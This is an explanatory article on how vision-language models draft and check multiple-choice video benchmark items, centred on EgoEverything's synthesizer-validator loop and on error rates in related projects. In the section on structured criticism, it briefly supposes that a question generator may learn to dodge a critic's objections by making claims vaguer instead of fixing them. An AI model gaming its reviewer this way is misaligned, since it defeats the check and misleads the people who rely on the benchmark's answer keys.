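# Video benchmarks written and checked by vision-language models

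## Video questions, answer keys and the models that write them

A video question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions about videos, with recorded answers, that researchers use to measure how well a program understands video. Most programs tested now are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video frames together with text and answer in text. Since about 2023, many benchmark builders have used language models to draft the questions. In newer projects, one VLM writes the question and its answer, another criticises the draft, and rules and human reviewers then screen what is left. This makes large benchmarks affordable, but the recorded answers often come from a model that may have misinterpreted the video.

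### The parts of an item

Someone wearing camera glasses makes coffee, carries the cup around the flat and later asks, "Where did I leave the cup?" *EgoEverything* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a close variant of this question as an example of what people would ask an assistant built into such glasses. To turn the question into a benchmark item, a writer adds a short list of answers: on the kitchen counter, on the desk, on the windowsill, beside the sofa, on the bathroom shelf. The question is called the stem. The answer that the benchmark records as correct, say the desk, is the key. The other four are distractors, which should be wrong but plausible. The item is tied to one video, and often to one moment in it, since the cup may move again later.

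Benchmark builders prefer multiple-choice questions because a program can grade them by comparing two letters, while free-text answers are hard to grade. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) showed this difficulty with still images in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*. A standard word-matching program gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 32% on one set of questions, and the score rose to 88% after people corrected the program's mistakes. A language-model judge worked better, but on another set, two versions of the same judge gave scores about 6% apart for identical answers.

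Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's choice matches the key. A model that picks at random among *k* options has an expected accuracy of 1/*k*, so the chance level is 25% with four options and 20% with five. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) uses eight options, so its chance level is 12.5%. If a model can answer a share *p* of the items without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. A score of 60% then corresponds to a *p* of 50% with five options and about 47% with four.

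Scores on small benchmarks are noisy. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 115 video benchmarks, allows about five percentage points for sampling error on 300 items. The chance level is also valid only if a guesser gains nothing from the order of the options, which isn't true if the correct answer appears in one position too often or a model favours one letter. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents each multiple-choice item in as many shuffled orders as it has options, and gives credit only if the model picks the right answer every time. Someone guessing afresh each time would pass a four-option item once in 256 attempts on average.

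### How a VLM takes in video

Software normally picks out still frames from a video at intervals and converts each into tokens, the units a VLM processes. The model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. Google's *Video understanding*, the developer guide to its Gemini models, gives the default as one frame per second, at 66 tokens per frame in low resolution and 258 otherwise. A window of a million tokens holds up to three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high resolution. An ordinary camera records about 30 frames a second, so the default leaves out about 29 of every 30.

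Many models get far less than that. *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for action recognition, limits GPT-5.4 to 256 frames and the open model InternVL3.5 to 48, and sets some of its limits to save computing. Spread over an hour of video, 256 frames is one every 14 seconds, and 48 is one every 75 seconds.

If frames come every *s* seconds and an event lasts *d* seconds, with *d* shorter than *s*, the event falls entirely between two frames with probability 1 − *d*/*s*. Putting a cup down might take five seconds, so at one frame every 75 seconds, the model misses it 93% of the time. The model may still see the cup on the desk in a later frame, but only if the wearer looks that way again.

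Liu and colleagues built their benchmark around events of this sort. In a sample of 300 of their videos, 87.7% of the events that decided the answer lasted no more than a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, and raising the rate to eight or 16 brought no further gain. People scored about 84% on a sample of the questions. Missing frames were not the only problem for the models. Human reviewers judged that the frames given to the open models at eight frames per second held enough evidence to answer more than nine in ten of the sampled questions, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly.

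Having too few tokens per frame can also make small objects hard to detect. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) compares three ways of dividing about 5,760 tokens among frames: 16 at full resolution, 64 at half or 256 at a quarter. That leaves roughly 360, 90 or 22 tokens per frame. At 22, each token covers more than 4% of the picture, so a cup at the far end of a room can vanish into the background. Tasks that depend on fine detail did better with fewer, sharper frames, and the others did better with many coarse ones. Song and colleagues found that 11 benchmarks gained clearly more from extra pixels and three from extra frames, while the rest showed little difference between the two. In *EgoEverything*, accuracy rose from about 44% to 55% as the objects in question got larger.

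Newer models can reduce the trade-off. In what Google calls agentic mode, recent Gemini models choose which parts of a video to load, and at what frame rate and resolution, using up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos. This should help most when the question already points to a moment. It should help less when a model is writing questions, because it must first find out what happened in the video. Selecting frames can also lose evidence. Liu and colleagues tried a method that picks frames by their relevance to the question, and its selections covered 567 of 609 decisive events, compared with 582 for evenly spaced frames.

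A VLM has the same blind spots when it writes a question as when it answers one. Suppose the camera wearer moves a cup from the kitchen counter to the desk between two sampled frames, and the model writing the question records "on the kitchen counter" as the answer. Another model given the same frames has no evidence that the key is wrong, and a better model that detects the move is marked incorrect.

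### Why builders turned to models

Writing good questions about long videos takes a lot of time. Tang and colleagues describe annotators who watch the footage repeatedly, check small details, think up hard questions and then rework the wording. *Video-MME-v2* took more than 3,300 hours of work for 3,200 questions about videos averaging ten minutes, or about an hour per question. *HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which used a language model to draft most of its questions, took a little over 800 hours for 12,976 questions about much longer videos, or under four minutes per question. The two projects differ in difficulty and amount of review, so the ratio overstates the time saved, but it shows why drafting questions with a model is appealing.

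Templates are the older way to cut the cost of writing questions. A builder writes a pattern once and fills in the objects. The resulting questions are cheap and consistent, but they sound formulaic. Tang and colleagues contrast "Is the light off in the video?" with what a person would say, "Did I forget to turn off the lights?" A language model can write the more natural kind at almost no extra cost.

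Benchmarks also stop separating models as scores rise, which keeps demand for new ones high. Song and colleagues count 605 video benchmarks in the past five years. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik, 2023) reported that none of the video models it tested reached 33% on its benchmark, where chance is 20% and people score about 76%. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reports 80.6% on EgoSchema for Gemini 3.6 Flash. When the options were withheld, two judging models accepted only 23% and 30% of Gemini's answers. Some of that drop comes from a strict pass mark, since the judges rated the average answer at 58 out of 100 and only 80 or more counted. Even so, a benchmark can stop separating models well before they can answer its questions without the options.

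### From narrations to agents

In early sets such as NExT-QA (2021), people wrote the questions, mostly about clips of less than a minute. For EgoSchema, Mangalam and colleagues had language models write them from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video with step-by-step human narrations of what the camera wearer did. The models received the narrations without the footage and wrote three questions for each three-minute clip, each with one right and four wrong answers. Rules removed malformed drafts, and a further filter removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone. Human curators then threw out at least three-quarters of the rest, leaving just over 5,000. HourVideo extended the method to recordings of 20 to 120 minutes. GPT-4 drafted the questions from Ego4D narrations and revised them after annotators' feedback, and experts refined those that remained. For causal,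 counterfactual, layout and navigation questions, GPT-4's drafts were poor enough that experts wrote all 658 by hand.

By 2025 builders were splitting the work among several model agents, each with its own instructions. Zhang and colleagues had some GPT-4o agents propose distractors for still-image questions and others criticise them, choose the hardest and check that only one answer was right. Builders soon used similar arrangements for long video. *EgoMemReason* (2026) turns week-long first-person recordings into captions and event summaries, then drafts questions from those; 15% of the drafts survive model filtering and human checks. In *EgoEverything* the writing and checking models can retrieve frames and clips themselves. As a result, much of the answer key depends on a model's reading of the footage rather than a human narrator's description.

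### Four ways an item can go wrong

The first fault is a wrong key, meaning that the video does not support the recorded answer or supports another option at least as well. It can start with an error in the source text. Chandrasegaran and colleagues found narrators calling a dishwasher a "plate rack", and a model given only that narration could easily record that the plates went onto a rack. Widely used benchmarks have wrong keys too. Piercy and colleagues had people relabel the long-video benchmark LVBench and corrected 20.5% of its keys.

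Some questions have more than one defensible answer. If the cup stands on the counter beside the sink, "on the counter" and "next to the sink" are both true. Loose wording can cause the same problem. "Where did the camera wearer leave the keys?" has several answers if there are several sets of keys or several trips, so the HourVideo experts narrowed it to where the wearer left the bike keys after coming home from shopping. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), which covers aerial footage, screens for items where more than one option remains defensible after a reviewer has watched the relevant stretch. Ambiguous items are not always distinguished from those with wrong keys. *TraceAV-Bench* (2026) classes both unsupported and non-unique keys as "answer error".

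Some questions can also be answered without the video. If a question asks where a coffee cup is and the choices are the desk, the roof, the oven, the washing machine and the fish tank, the desk is the obvious guess. Model-written questions seem prone to this problem. Song and colleagues found that 34% of benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 were vulnerable to shortcuts that use no visual input, up from 19% of earlier ones, and they suggest that using language models to help write the questions may be a cause.

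Last, some questions are ones no user would ask, such as "How many cups are on the shelf at 04:12 in the video?" A person looking for a cup does not know the timestamp and does not think of the morning as a video. This is a real defect in a benchmark meant to predict how useful an assistant will be, but it hardly matters in a pure test of counting.

Of the four flaws, a wrong key does the most harm. A model that understands the video still gets the point when a question is odd or easy to guess. When an item has two defensible answers, models that choose the unrecorded one lose the point. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly loses the point, and models that repeat the writer's mistake gain it. If all the keys corrected in LVBench had been plainly wrong, a flawless model would have scored 79.5% on the original version, and a higher score would have meant that a model had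 answered some questions incorrectly.

A wrong answer key is also the hardest of these faults to find with simple checks. A word filter can catch a stray timestamp, and testing a model without the video can show that an item is guessable. But a wrong key can look sensible in the text, and finding it usually means watching the footage at the right moment and in enough detail.

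## How one model writes a question and another checks it

*EgoEverything* has more than 5,000 multiple-choice questions on over 100 hours of video from camera glasses. Tang and colleagues spell out what each of their two models receives and does. Other software first summarises the footage and picks an object to ask about. The synthesizer model then writes a question and its answer key, and the validator model reviews both.

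### Summarising the footage

The video comes from two existing collections, both recorded on smart glasses that also tracked where the wearer was looking. Aria Everyday Activities (AEA) has 143 clips of daily life in five indoor locations, totaling about 7.3 hours. Nymeria has about 300 hours from around 50 locations, and the benchmark uses part of it. Nymeria comes with time-aligned narration that describes the main events and the objects people handled. AEA has no such text, so the builders had to produce some.

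The method first cuts each AEA clip into segments. An image network called ResNet-50 turns every frame into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, and the k-means algorithm sorts similar-looking frames into *K* groups. Each frame then takes the most common group label within five frames on either side, which smooths out brief label changes. Consecutive frames with the same label become one segment of at least two seconds. A VLM summarizes what the wearer does, and people check the summaries to remove errors.

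*K* sets how finely the method divides a clip. Tang and colleagues tried 8, 12 and 16, and kept 12 because it led to the best final questions. Larger values gave finer but wordier summaries, while smaller ones merged separate actions. Because the method groups by appearance, two different jobs at the same kitchen counter can still end up in one segment.

Both the synthesizer and the validator use the action summary to select which parts of the video to view. If the summary leaves out the moment when the wearer carries a cup to another room, it won't direct either model to that footage. AEA can supply at most 7.3 of the benchmark's 100-odd hours, so for most of the video the two models presumably depend on Nymeria's narration instead.

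### Choosing an object near the wearer's gaze

Next, a VLM detects the objects in each segment and gives each one a label and a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the VLM often detects the same object more than once. To remove the repeats, the software crops the image around each detected object and encodes the crop with CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers. It then merges objects whose encodings are very similar. This step could also merge two matching white cups into one, and a question about "the white cup" would then have two possible answers.

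The software picks a frame at random from the segment, the target frame, and then draws one object from it, the target object. People tend to ask about things they have looked at, so the draw favours objects near the wearer's gaze. The weight of an object is

S(*o*) ∝ exp(−‖*o* − *f*‖² / 2*θ*²)

where *o* is the centre of the object's bounding box, *f* is the point the wearer is looking at, and ‖*o* − *f*‖ is the distance between them in pixels. This is a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill centred on the gaze. The parameter *θ* sets its width, and Tang and colleagues use 400 pixels. Dividing each object's weight by the total for the frame gives its probability of selection.

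In an invented kitchen frame, a cup is 150 pixels from the gaze, a kettle 420 and a tea towel 900. Their weights are 0.93, 0.58 and 0.08, so the software picks the cup 59% of the time, the kettle 36% and the towel 5%. It would pick the cup almost every time if *θ* were 100 pixels, and the three objects would have nearly equal chances if *θ* were 2,000.

A width of 400 pixels is large for frames from Meta's Aria glasses, which measure 1,408 by 1,408 pixels. If objects were spread evenly over a frame and the wearer looked at its centre, slightly more than half of the targets would lie over 400 pixels away, because there is much more area far from the gaze than close to it. The benchmark therefore includes many objects that the wearer barely noticed. Tang and colleagues want this mixture, and call the gaze a "weak attention prior" rather than a record of what the user intends to ask. They acknowledge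 that one fixed width may not suit every person or task.

The sampler does concentrate questions around the wearer's gaze. When Gemini 1.5 Pro received only a square around the gaze, about a tenth of each frame, it scored 52.7%. With that square hidden and the rest of the frame visible, it scored 37.7%, barely above the 35.9% it scored with no video. It scored 63.1% with full frames, so the surroundings still helped. These results don't show whether a wearer would really ask the questions.

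Questions about objects further from the gaze are also harder. The score of VideoLLaMA3-7B, a small open model, fell from 55% to 30% as the distance grew. Tang and colleagues attribute this to current models' weakness with peripheral detail. Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the drop, because a synthesizer that interprets peripheral objects poorly will write more wrong keys for questions about them.

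### Drafting the question

The synthesizer starts with the action summary, the target frame, its timestamp and the bounding box. The summary and timestamp indicate what the wearer was doing, and the box shows which object to examine. The synthesizer drafts a question that someone might ask in daily life, such as "Did I leave the cup on the counter?" It then identifies what other information it needs to write the options and the answer key.

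To save computing, the synthesizer does not take in the whole video. It has two tools:

- **GetFrame** returns a single high-resolution frame at a time the model chooses. It is meant for static details, such as the colour of a cup or what stands next to it.
- **GetSegment** returns a clip between two chosen times, at reduced quality. It is meant for actions, such as someone picking the cup up.

The model calls a tool, examines the result and decides whether it needs more, repeating this until it has enough to write the item. This can take far fewer tokens than reading the whole video. At Gemini's default frame rate and above low resolution, reading a 25-minute video once takes 387,000 tokens, while half a dozen frames at the same setting take about 1,500. However, the model has to guess where the evidence is, and it misses any short action that falls outside the frames and clips it requests.

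Each item also has a question time, the moment at which the imagined wearer asks. If the target frame is at time *t*₀ and the video ends at *T*, the pipeline picks the question time uniformly at random between *t*₀ + 3 minutes and *T*. In most earlier benchmarks, questions come only before a clip starts or after it ends. Here the wearer can ask partway through the day, and the answer key must be correct at that moment. If a cup was on the counter in the target frame but is on the desk at the question time, "on the counter" is wrong.

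The three-minute minimum also limits which footage is usable, because a target in the last three minutes of a video leaves no room for a question. AEA's clips average just over three minutes, so in an average clip only a target in the first few seconds would qualify. Unless the builders joined clips together, most AEA questions must come from the longer clips.

Tang and colleagues compared the 10% of items with the shortest gaps between target frame and question to the 10% with the longest. VideoLLaMA3-7B scored 49% on the short-gap items and 33.3% on the long-gap items. They conclude that models handle varied question times inconsistently. But long gaps occur only in long videos, where a model's fixed number of frames is spread more thinly, so the drop may have as much to do with video length as with recall. They also measure the gap from the target frame rather than from the last time the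 object was visible, so a cup in a target frame twelve minutes before the question may also have been in view one minute before it.

### What the validator checks

The synthesizer submits its question, options and answer key with the evidence it found. The validator has the same summary and tools, but not the starting point the synthesizer was given.

| | Synthesizer | Validator |
|---|---|---|
| Action summary | Yes | Yes |
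| Target frame | Yes | No |
| Target object and its box | Yes | No |
| GetFrame and GetSegment | Yes | Yes |
| Question, options and key | Writes them | Receives them |
| Supporting evidence | Collects and submits it | Receives it and adds at least one piece |

The synthesizer has the target, so it can identify "my cup" as the blue cup inside the box. The validator isn't given the target and has to work from the question's wording, as a model taking the finished test will, so it is better placed to detect that the kitchen contains two cups. The separation is only partial, because the question usually names the object and the supporting evidence may well point to the target frame or one close to it. Tang and colleagues do not describe what form that evidence takes.

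The validator checks whether the item is factually accurate and unambiguous and whether the question is clear. It must also find at least one piece of evidence, beyond what the synthesizer supplied, that makes the item more credible. This requirement prevents the validator from approving a plausible question and justification without opening the video.

If the validator finds a fault, it returns feedback, and the synthesizer revises the item and resubmits it. The pipeline discards items that haven't passed after two rounds of review. Read literally, this rule allows only one revision, between the first review and the second. If half of all drafts passed the first review and half of the revised ones passed the second, three-quarters of the items would survive, a third of them in revised form.

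A limit on rounds saves money and stops the synthesizer from submitting version after version until the validator accepts a flawed one. But it also discards a good question with two separate problems if the validator flags only one of them per round.

### An invented item, from draft to acceptance

The following invented item follows the steps that Tang and colleagues describe and uses the cup from the kitchen frame above. The recording lasts 25 minutes, and the target frame is at 4:10, when the wearer is making coffee. The earliest possible question time is therefore 7:10, and the pipeline draws 16:40. According to the action summary, the wearer makes coffee and wipes the counter, works at a desk from 8:00 to 15:00, and then fills the washing machine. The summary does not mention the cup again.

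The synthesizer has the summary, the frame at 4:10 and a box around a blue cup. It drafts the question "Where did I leave my cup?" and looks for the cup. GetFrame at 5:20 shows it on the kitchen counter beside the kettle, and GetSegment from 5:20 to 6:00 shows the wearer wiping around it. The synthesizer then stops searching and writes five options, including the kitchen counter and the desk. It records "on the kitchen counter" as the correct answer and submits the frame at 5:20 and the clip as evidence.

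In the first review, the validator has the summary, the item and the submitted evidence, but not the box that marks the cup the synthesizer started from. The frame at 5:20 supports the key, but the question comes more than eleven minutes later, and the summary places the wearer in another room for much of that time. The validator calls GetSegment from 7:40 to 8:20, which shows the wearer walking to the desk with a blue cup in one hand. GetFrame at 9:05 shows the cup beside the keyboard. The validator also opens a frame from 15:10, when the wearer passes through the kitchen, and it shows a white cup on the draining rack.

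The checking model returns two criticisms. The first is that the answer key is out of date, because the blue cup left the kitchen before the question is asked. The second is that "my cup" could refer to either cup, so the question could have two answers.

The synthesizer now has the criticism and the times to check. It calls GetFrame at 14:50, just before the wearer gets up, and finds the blue cup still on the desk. It changes the question to "Where did I leave the coffee I made?", which excludes the white cup, and changes the key to "on the desk". The options can stay the same. "On the kitchen counter" is now a good distractor because it was true earlier in the video and will mislead a model that missed the move.

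In the second review, the validator has the revised item and the frame from 14:50. The wearer could have moved the cup again in the almost two minutes after that frame, so the validator calls GetSegment from 14:50 to 16:40. The clip shows the wearer leaving the desk with empty hands and not returning. With this clip as the additional piece of evidence, the validator accepts the item.

The correction depended on which part of the video the validator checked first. If it had called GetFrame at 5:25 instead, it would have found the cup on the kitchen counter, agreed with the draft and added the frame as further evidence. The frame would be new and accurate, but the item's answer key would still be wrong. The rule requires another piece of evidence, and a model can comply without checking the period in which the answer might have changed.

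The example also assumes that the validator is given the time at which the question is asked. Tang and colleagues give the formula for this time but do not mention passing it to the validator. Without it, the validator could still detect that the cup had moved, but it couldn't determine which of the two locations was the correct answer.

### Faults that the builders found

Tang and colleagues report three kinds of fault that can remain after both models have finished.

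Some questions are about misidentified objects. The detector may label a coffee grinder as a pepper mill, or the synthesizer may later misidentify the object in the box. The draft then contains a well-formed question about a pepper mill that isn't in the room. To catch the mistake, the validator has to open a frame in which the object is large and sharp enough to recognise, and identify it differently from the draft. Since the validator never receives the box, it may also match the wording to a different object.

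Some answers describe a location relative to the viewer. A cup that is to the left of the sink from one side of a kitchen island is to the right of it from the other. The camera in this footage sits on someone's head and turns with it, so a description taken from one frame can be false a few seconds later. If the validator checks a frame filmed from the opposite side, it may reject an answer that was true in the frame the synthesizer used. Naming fixed landmarks avoids the problem, because "between the sink and the fridge" is true from both sides.

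The third fault is an unsuitable target. The Gaussian weight depends only on an object's position, so a skirting board close to the gaze outweighs a set of keys near the edge of the frame. People look at floors and door frames as they walk, but few later ask about either. The synthesizer has to write about whatever target it receives, and the resulting item can pass the validator, which checks only that it is accurate, unambiguous and clear. Even if the validator rejected an item because of its target, the loop as described would send the item back for rewording without replacing the target. Checking whether the object is suitable would help more before the synthesizer starts, when replacing a target takes one more random draw.

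Questions with spatial wording or odd subjects can still have correct answer keys, so better instructions would probably reduce these problems. Misidentification is harder to fix this way because it depends on how well the models can make out what is in the footage.

### What remains unknown about the loop

Tang and colleagues do not name the model used for either role. They describe the synthesizer only as a pretrained VLM fine-tuned to use the two tools. Other recent projects disclose more. *PlaylistEval* (2026) publishes every prompt and names the model that ran each step. In *LongVidSearch*, Yu, Duan and Zhang (2026) report that GPT-5.2 drafted their questions and that GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-235B checked them.

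Without the models' names, readers outside the project cannot judge how well the two models could interpret this footage, or whether the validator was a second copy of the synthesizer with different instructions. They also cannot tell whether any model on the leaderboard is related to the one that wrote the questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest among the VLMs tested, and that result would deserve more caution if a Gemini model had written the answer keys.

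*EgoEverything* also does not report what share of drafts the validator rejected. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, report most of the losses stage by stage, from 11,612 drafts to 3,000 finished items. *EgoEverything* does report that its later rule and blind filters passed around half of the items, and that human annotators adopted about 70% of those they saw. The annotators therefore turned down roughly three in ten items that the validator had approved, though some of these may have had awkward wording or a dull subject rather than a wrong answer key. Whether the validator was worth running also depends on how many bad drafts it stopped, which the paper does not report.

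The most useful missing result is a comparison of question quality with and without the validator. The synthesizer gathers evidence before it submits anything, so most of the benefit might come from giving one model good tools. It is equally possible that the validator removes most of the wrong answer keys. Tang and colleagues evidently had some way to compare question quality, since they used it to choose *K*, but they do not report this comparison.

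A builder running a loop like this one can do the test with little extra work by saving each first draft before the validator reads it. People then check a random sample of first drafts and another of accepted items, without knowing which is which. With 300 items in each sample, a fall in wrong keys from 30% to 20% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish the fall from no effect. The *EgoEverything* annotators averaged a little over a minute per question, and at that pace the 600 checks would take about 11 hours. Carefully checking keys against long video would be slower, but even at five minutes per item it would take 50 hours, an eighth of the project's human review time.

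## Choosing what the validator sees, returns and decides

The *EgoEverything* validator can open the video, reads the proposed answer and returns written criticism. The pipeline drops any item that still fails after two reviews. Other benchmark builders have made different choices on each of these points, and a few have measured how their choice affected the questions.

### Text or footage

The cheapest validator to run reads only text. *VIRA-Bench* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,322 questions about clips of up to a minute from online English lessons. GPT-4o turned each clip into a record of timestamped screen events, speech and student behaviour. Researchers checked every record against its clip, corrected errors, and removed 110 of the 1,480 clips because they could not repair gaps or contradictions in the evidence. GPT-5 then wrote the questions from the corrected records.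 Two models from other developers, GLM-5V-Turbo and Claude Haiku 4.5, checked whether the record supported each answer key. According to the paper's main text, these validators also answered the questions from the full input, but according to its appendix they received only the record.

A record of a short clip is small enough for the validator to consider all at once, and here a person has already checked it. But the validator can't find anything the record leaves out. If a teacher circles a word and later erases the circle, and the record includes only the circling, the validator will approve a key in which the word is still circled. Human checking also takes more work as the footage gets longer. The finished benchmark covers about nine hours of video, and checking the 100-odd hours of *EgoEverything* in the same way would take far more work.

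Another option is to show the validator only the frames or clips that the synthesizer used. The validator can then judge whether they support the answer key, but not whether something elsewhere in the video contradicts it. *Open-OmniCoach* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance project that produces training data rather than a benchmark, checks both. A model answers each question once from the cited segments alone and once from the full video with sound. The project keeps an item only if both answers match the key.

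In the invented coffee-cup example, the first pass would answer "on the kitchen counter" from the frame at 5:20, and the second should answer "on the desk" from the full video. This disagreement would show that the key is outdated. However, the second pass takes a lot of computation on long recordings and is also the most likely to miss a brief event between sampled frames.

### Judging a key or answering first

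A validator that is given the answer key can look for support for that answer and stop when it finds some, so hiding the key prevents this. In *Open-OmniCoach*, a fresh solver (a model call that isn't given the earlier work) answers each multiple-choice question from the original footage, without the key or the six options. A separate text-only check then compares the solver's answer with every option, again without the key. The pipeline accepts the item only if exactly one option matches and that option is the key.

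With the options hidden, the solver can't pick the most likely of six answers or work backwards from them, so it will rarely agree with a wrong key by luck. Comparing its answer with the options also catches some ambiguous items. If the solver answers "on the desk, next to the keyboard" and the options include both "on the desk" and "beside the keyboard", two options match and the item fails.

The drawback is that the method keeps only questions the solver can answer. This is acceptable for training data, but a benchmark needs questions that current models get wrong. In the final *VIRA-Bench*, both validators chose the key on 442 items, one did on 587, and neither did on 293. Requiring both to agree with the key would have removed two-thirds of the benchmark. Human experts accepted most of the items they audited, so many of these disagreements were probably the validators' mistakes.

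The same figures also raise doubts about validators that judge a key. The pipeline was supposed to remove any item whose key the record did not explicitly support, yet both validators had chosen an option other than the key on 293 of the remaining items. Seeing the key may have helped them find evidence they had overlooked, or they may have accepted it too easily, and the published counts fit either explanation.

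A benchmark builder can avoid the worst problems of both approaches by using the solver's fresh answer to sort items instead of rejecting them. Items where that answer matches the key get a light check, and a person watches the footage for the rest.

The fresh answer does have to come from a separate call. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns published medical case reports into sets of three to six questions with ten options each. Near the end of its pipeline, a single model call audits each set against the case report, then plays an examinee who can't see the report, under an instruction to "erase all memory" of it. But the report is still in the model's input. A second call without the report would test much more directly whether the questions are solvable.

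### Verdict, score or criticism

A verdict without an explanation is easy to count and gives the synthesizer no feedback to exploit. But it also doesn't help repair questions, so a good question with one badly written answer option is discarded.

A score lets the builder choose how strict to be. In *AutoConverter*, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for still images, GPT-4o rates from 1 to 5 how confident it is that an item has a single correct answer. The team had people check 2,400 of the rated items:

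| Score | Items with this score | Share that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 95% |

Higher scores indicate better items, except that items scored 1 were no worse than items scored 2, and about half of each were correct. The larger problem is the top score of 5, which 86% of items received. About 400 of those items (5%) were faulty, slightly more than the faulty items at all the lower scores combined. No cut-off would remove them without discarding the whole benchmark.

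Structured criticism helps the generator revise its questions. For each question, the critic in *LiveClin* returns one yes-or-no judgment on correctness and clarity, another on difficulty, and a written explanation of each. The generator then receives the source report, its earlier questions and the criticism. Separate fields also let builders count how often each kind of fault occurs and check whether revisions fix it. However, the generator rewrites the whole set each time, so fixing one question can introduce a mistake into another. The generator may also learn what the critic objects to and avoid objections by making a claim vaguer instead of correcting it.

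### When the loop stops

*VIRA-Bench* discards a question if it still fails after three rounds of generating, judging and regenerating. *LiveClin* allows up to ten cycles, stopping when the critic rates every question in a set accurate and more than 60% of them difficult enough. OpenAI's o3 is both its generator and its critic. Of 2,150 case reports, 2,092 produced a set that met both criteria, and the pipeline discarded the rest.

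A low limit on revision rounds favours questions that are easy to write correctly. A question that combines three events contains more details the validator could flag than one about a single object, so it is more likely to run out of rounds. The finished benchmark can be simpler than its builders intended as a result. A high limit keeps more of the source material but gives a faulty item more chances to pass. If revisions never remove a fault and the validator misses it 20% of the time, independently at each review, the item passes 36% of the time with a limit of two reviews, 49% with three and 89% with ten.

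That is a worst case, since good criticism does lead to repairs. *LiveClin* reports a test on 200 cases in which physicians passed 93% of the sets from the generator and critic. Still, the critic's eventual approval of 97% of sets is weak evidence of their quality by itself.

*VIRA-Bench* enforces its difficulty requirement by sending back questions that both validators answer correctly and consider trivial. This removes easy questions, but a wrong answer key can also make a question look hard.

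Builders can check their own limit on rounds by recording the round in which each item passed and having people review a sample from each round. If items that passed in later rounds have more faults, the limit is too high or those items need closer human review.

### Splitting the work among several agents

Making a question hard and keeping it correct are competing goals. The most tempting distractor is often one that is nearly true, and a single model asked for both may sacrifice one. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the tasks to separate GPT-4o agents:

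- Five proposers write distractors, each based on one kind of mistake: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data or being misled by the question.
- A reviewer criticises the distractors, and the proposers revise them.
- A selector picks the three hardest.
- An evaluator gives the finished item its score from 1 to 5.
- If the score is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, for at most three rounds.

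The team tested the arrangement on exam questions by removing one part at a time. With the full arrangement, four test models had an average accuracy of 40.7%. Removing the reviewer raised this to 42.7%, so the questions were slightly easier. Removing the evaluator and refiner lowered it to 37.8%, and the average correctness score dropped from 4.69 to 4.28. Some of the extra difficulty evidently came from distractors that were too close to the truth. The drop in the correctness score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the refiner uses feedback from the agent that gives the score.

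None of these agents checks the answer key. The system was designed to add distractors to existing questions, so the evaluator treats the recorded answer as correct and checks only whether a distractor is also correct. Annotators traced 59% of the errors in the faulty items to the original answers. The missing check would be more serious in a pipeline where a model also writes the key. Before dividing the work, a builder should list the possible faults and assign an agent to check for each.

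### Taking the key from outside the model

In all of these systems except *AutoConverter*, which starts from existing answers, the answer key comes from a model's reading of footage or text. Builders can avoid that reading by fixing the facts first and generating a video to fit them. *VGenST-Bench* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about space and time. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a list of objects with their attributes and positions, then a timeline of what happens to them. GPT-5-mini checks both texts, including whether the timeline leads a viewer to only one answer, and returns any rule that failed. Image and video generators then produce the clip, and another model call writes questions from the same object list and timeline.

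If the plan specifies that a blue cup moves from the counter to the desk, the answer key is "on the desk", and no model has to detect the move to record it. The builder can also request rare events or create a hundred versions of the same situation.

The risk now is that the video generator won't follow the plan. It might turn the blue cup green halfway through or leave it on the counter. No model checks the finished clips or questions, so human reviewers have to find these faults. The researchers removed clearly defective clips themselves, and reviewers then rejected 9.6% of the remaining 1,200. They rejected 22% of the clips in which the camera had to fly between landmarks, the hardest type of scene to generate. They rejected only 93 of 9,800 questions about the clips that passed. People later scored 99% on the benchmark, which suggests that few wrong answer keys remained.

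The method suits tests of specific skills better than tests of an assistant that will watch real homes. Viewers correctly labelled 63% of the generated clips as fake, and ranked them below real footage for realism and for consistency over time. A model's score on such clips may not predict how well it handles footage from a shaky head-mounted camera in a messy kitchen.

Human narrations like those behind EgoSchema and HourVideo are another outside source for the answer key. The footage is still real, but the benchmark can safely test only what the narrator recorded correctly. For example, "puts down the cup" doesn't specify where the cup went, so if a model fills in the location, the key depends on the model again.

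### How well models catch mistakes

The clearest comparison with and without a critic comes from medical text. In a 200-case test in *LiveClin*, physicians passed 84.5% of the sets that the generator wrote alone and 93% of those that also went through the critic. The 8.5-point gain has a margin of error of about six points. The critic raised the cost from $35 to $222 per hundred case reports, still far below the $4,534 for physician-written questions.

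The later judge seems to have caught most of the remaining faulty sets. The reported percentages are consistent with the judge approving 182 of the 200 sets and physicians passing 179 of those. If these were the same sets as before and the physicians' verdicts had not changed, the judge caught 11 of 14 faulty sets (79%) and wrongly rejected seven of 186 sound ones (4%). However, the physicians could read the judge's explanations, which may have changed their verdicts.

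Both the critic and the judge had the source report, so much of their work was comparing one text with another. Checks that depend on images look weaker. If scores below 5 in the table above count as rejections, Zhang and colleagues' evaluator rejected about 48% of the faulty items and about 11% of the sound ones. It may do better on fresh drafts, because these faults had remained after refinement and many were wrong original answers that it was not designed to question.

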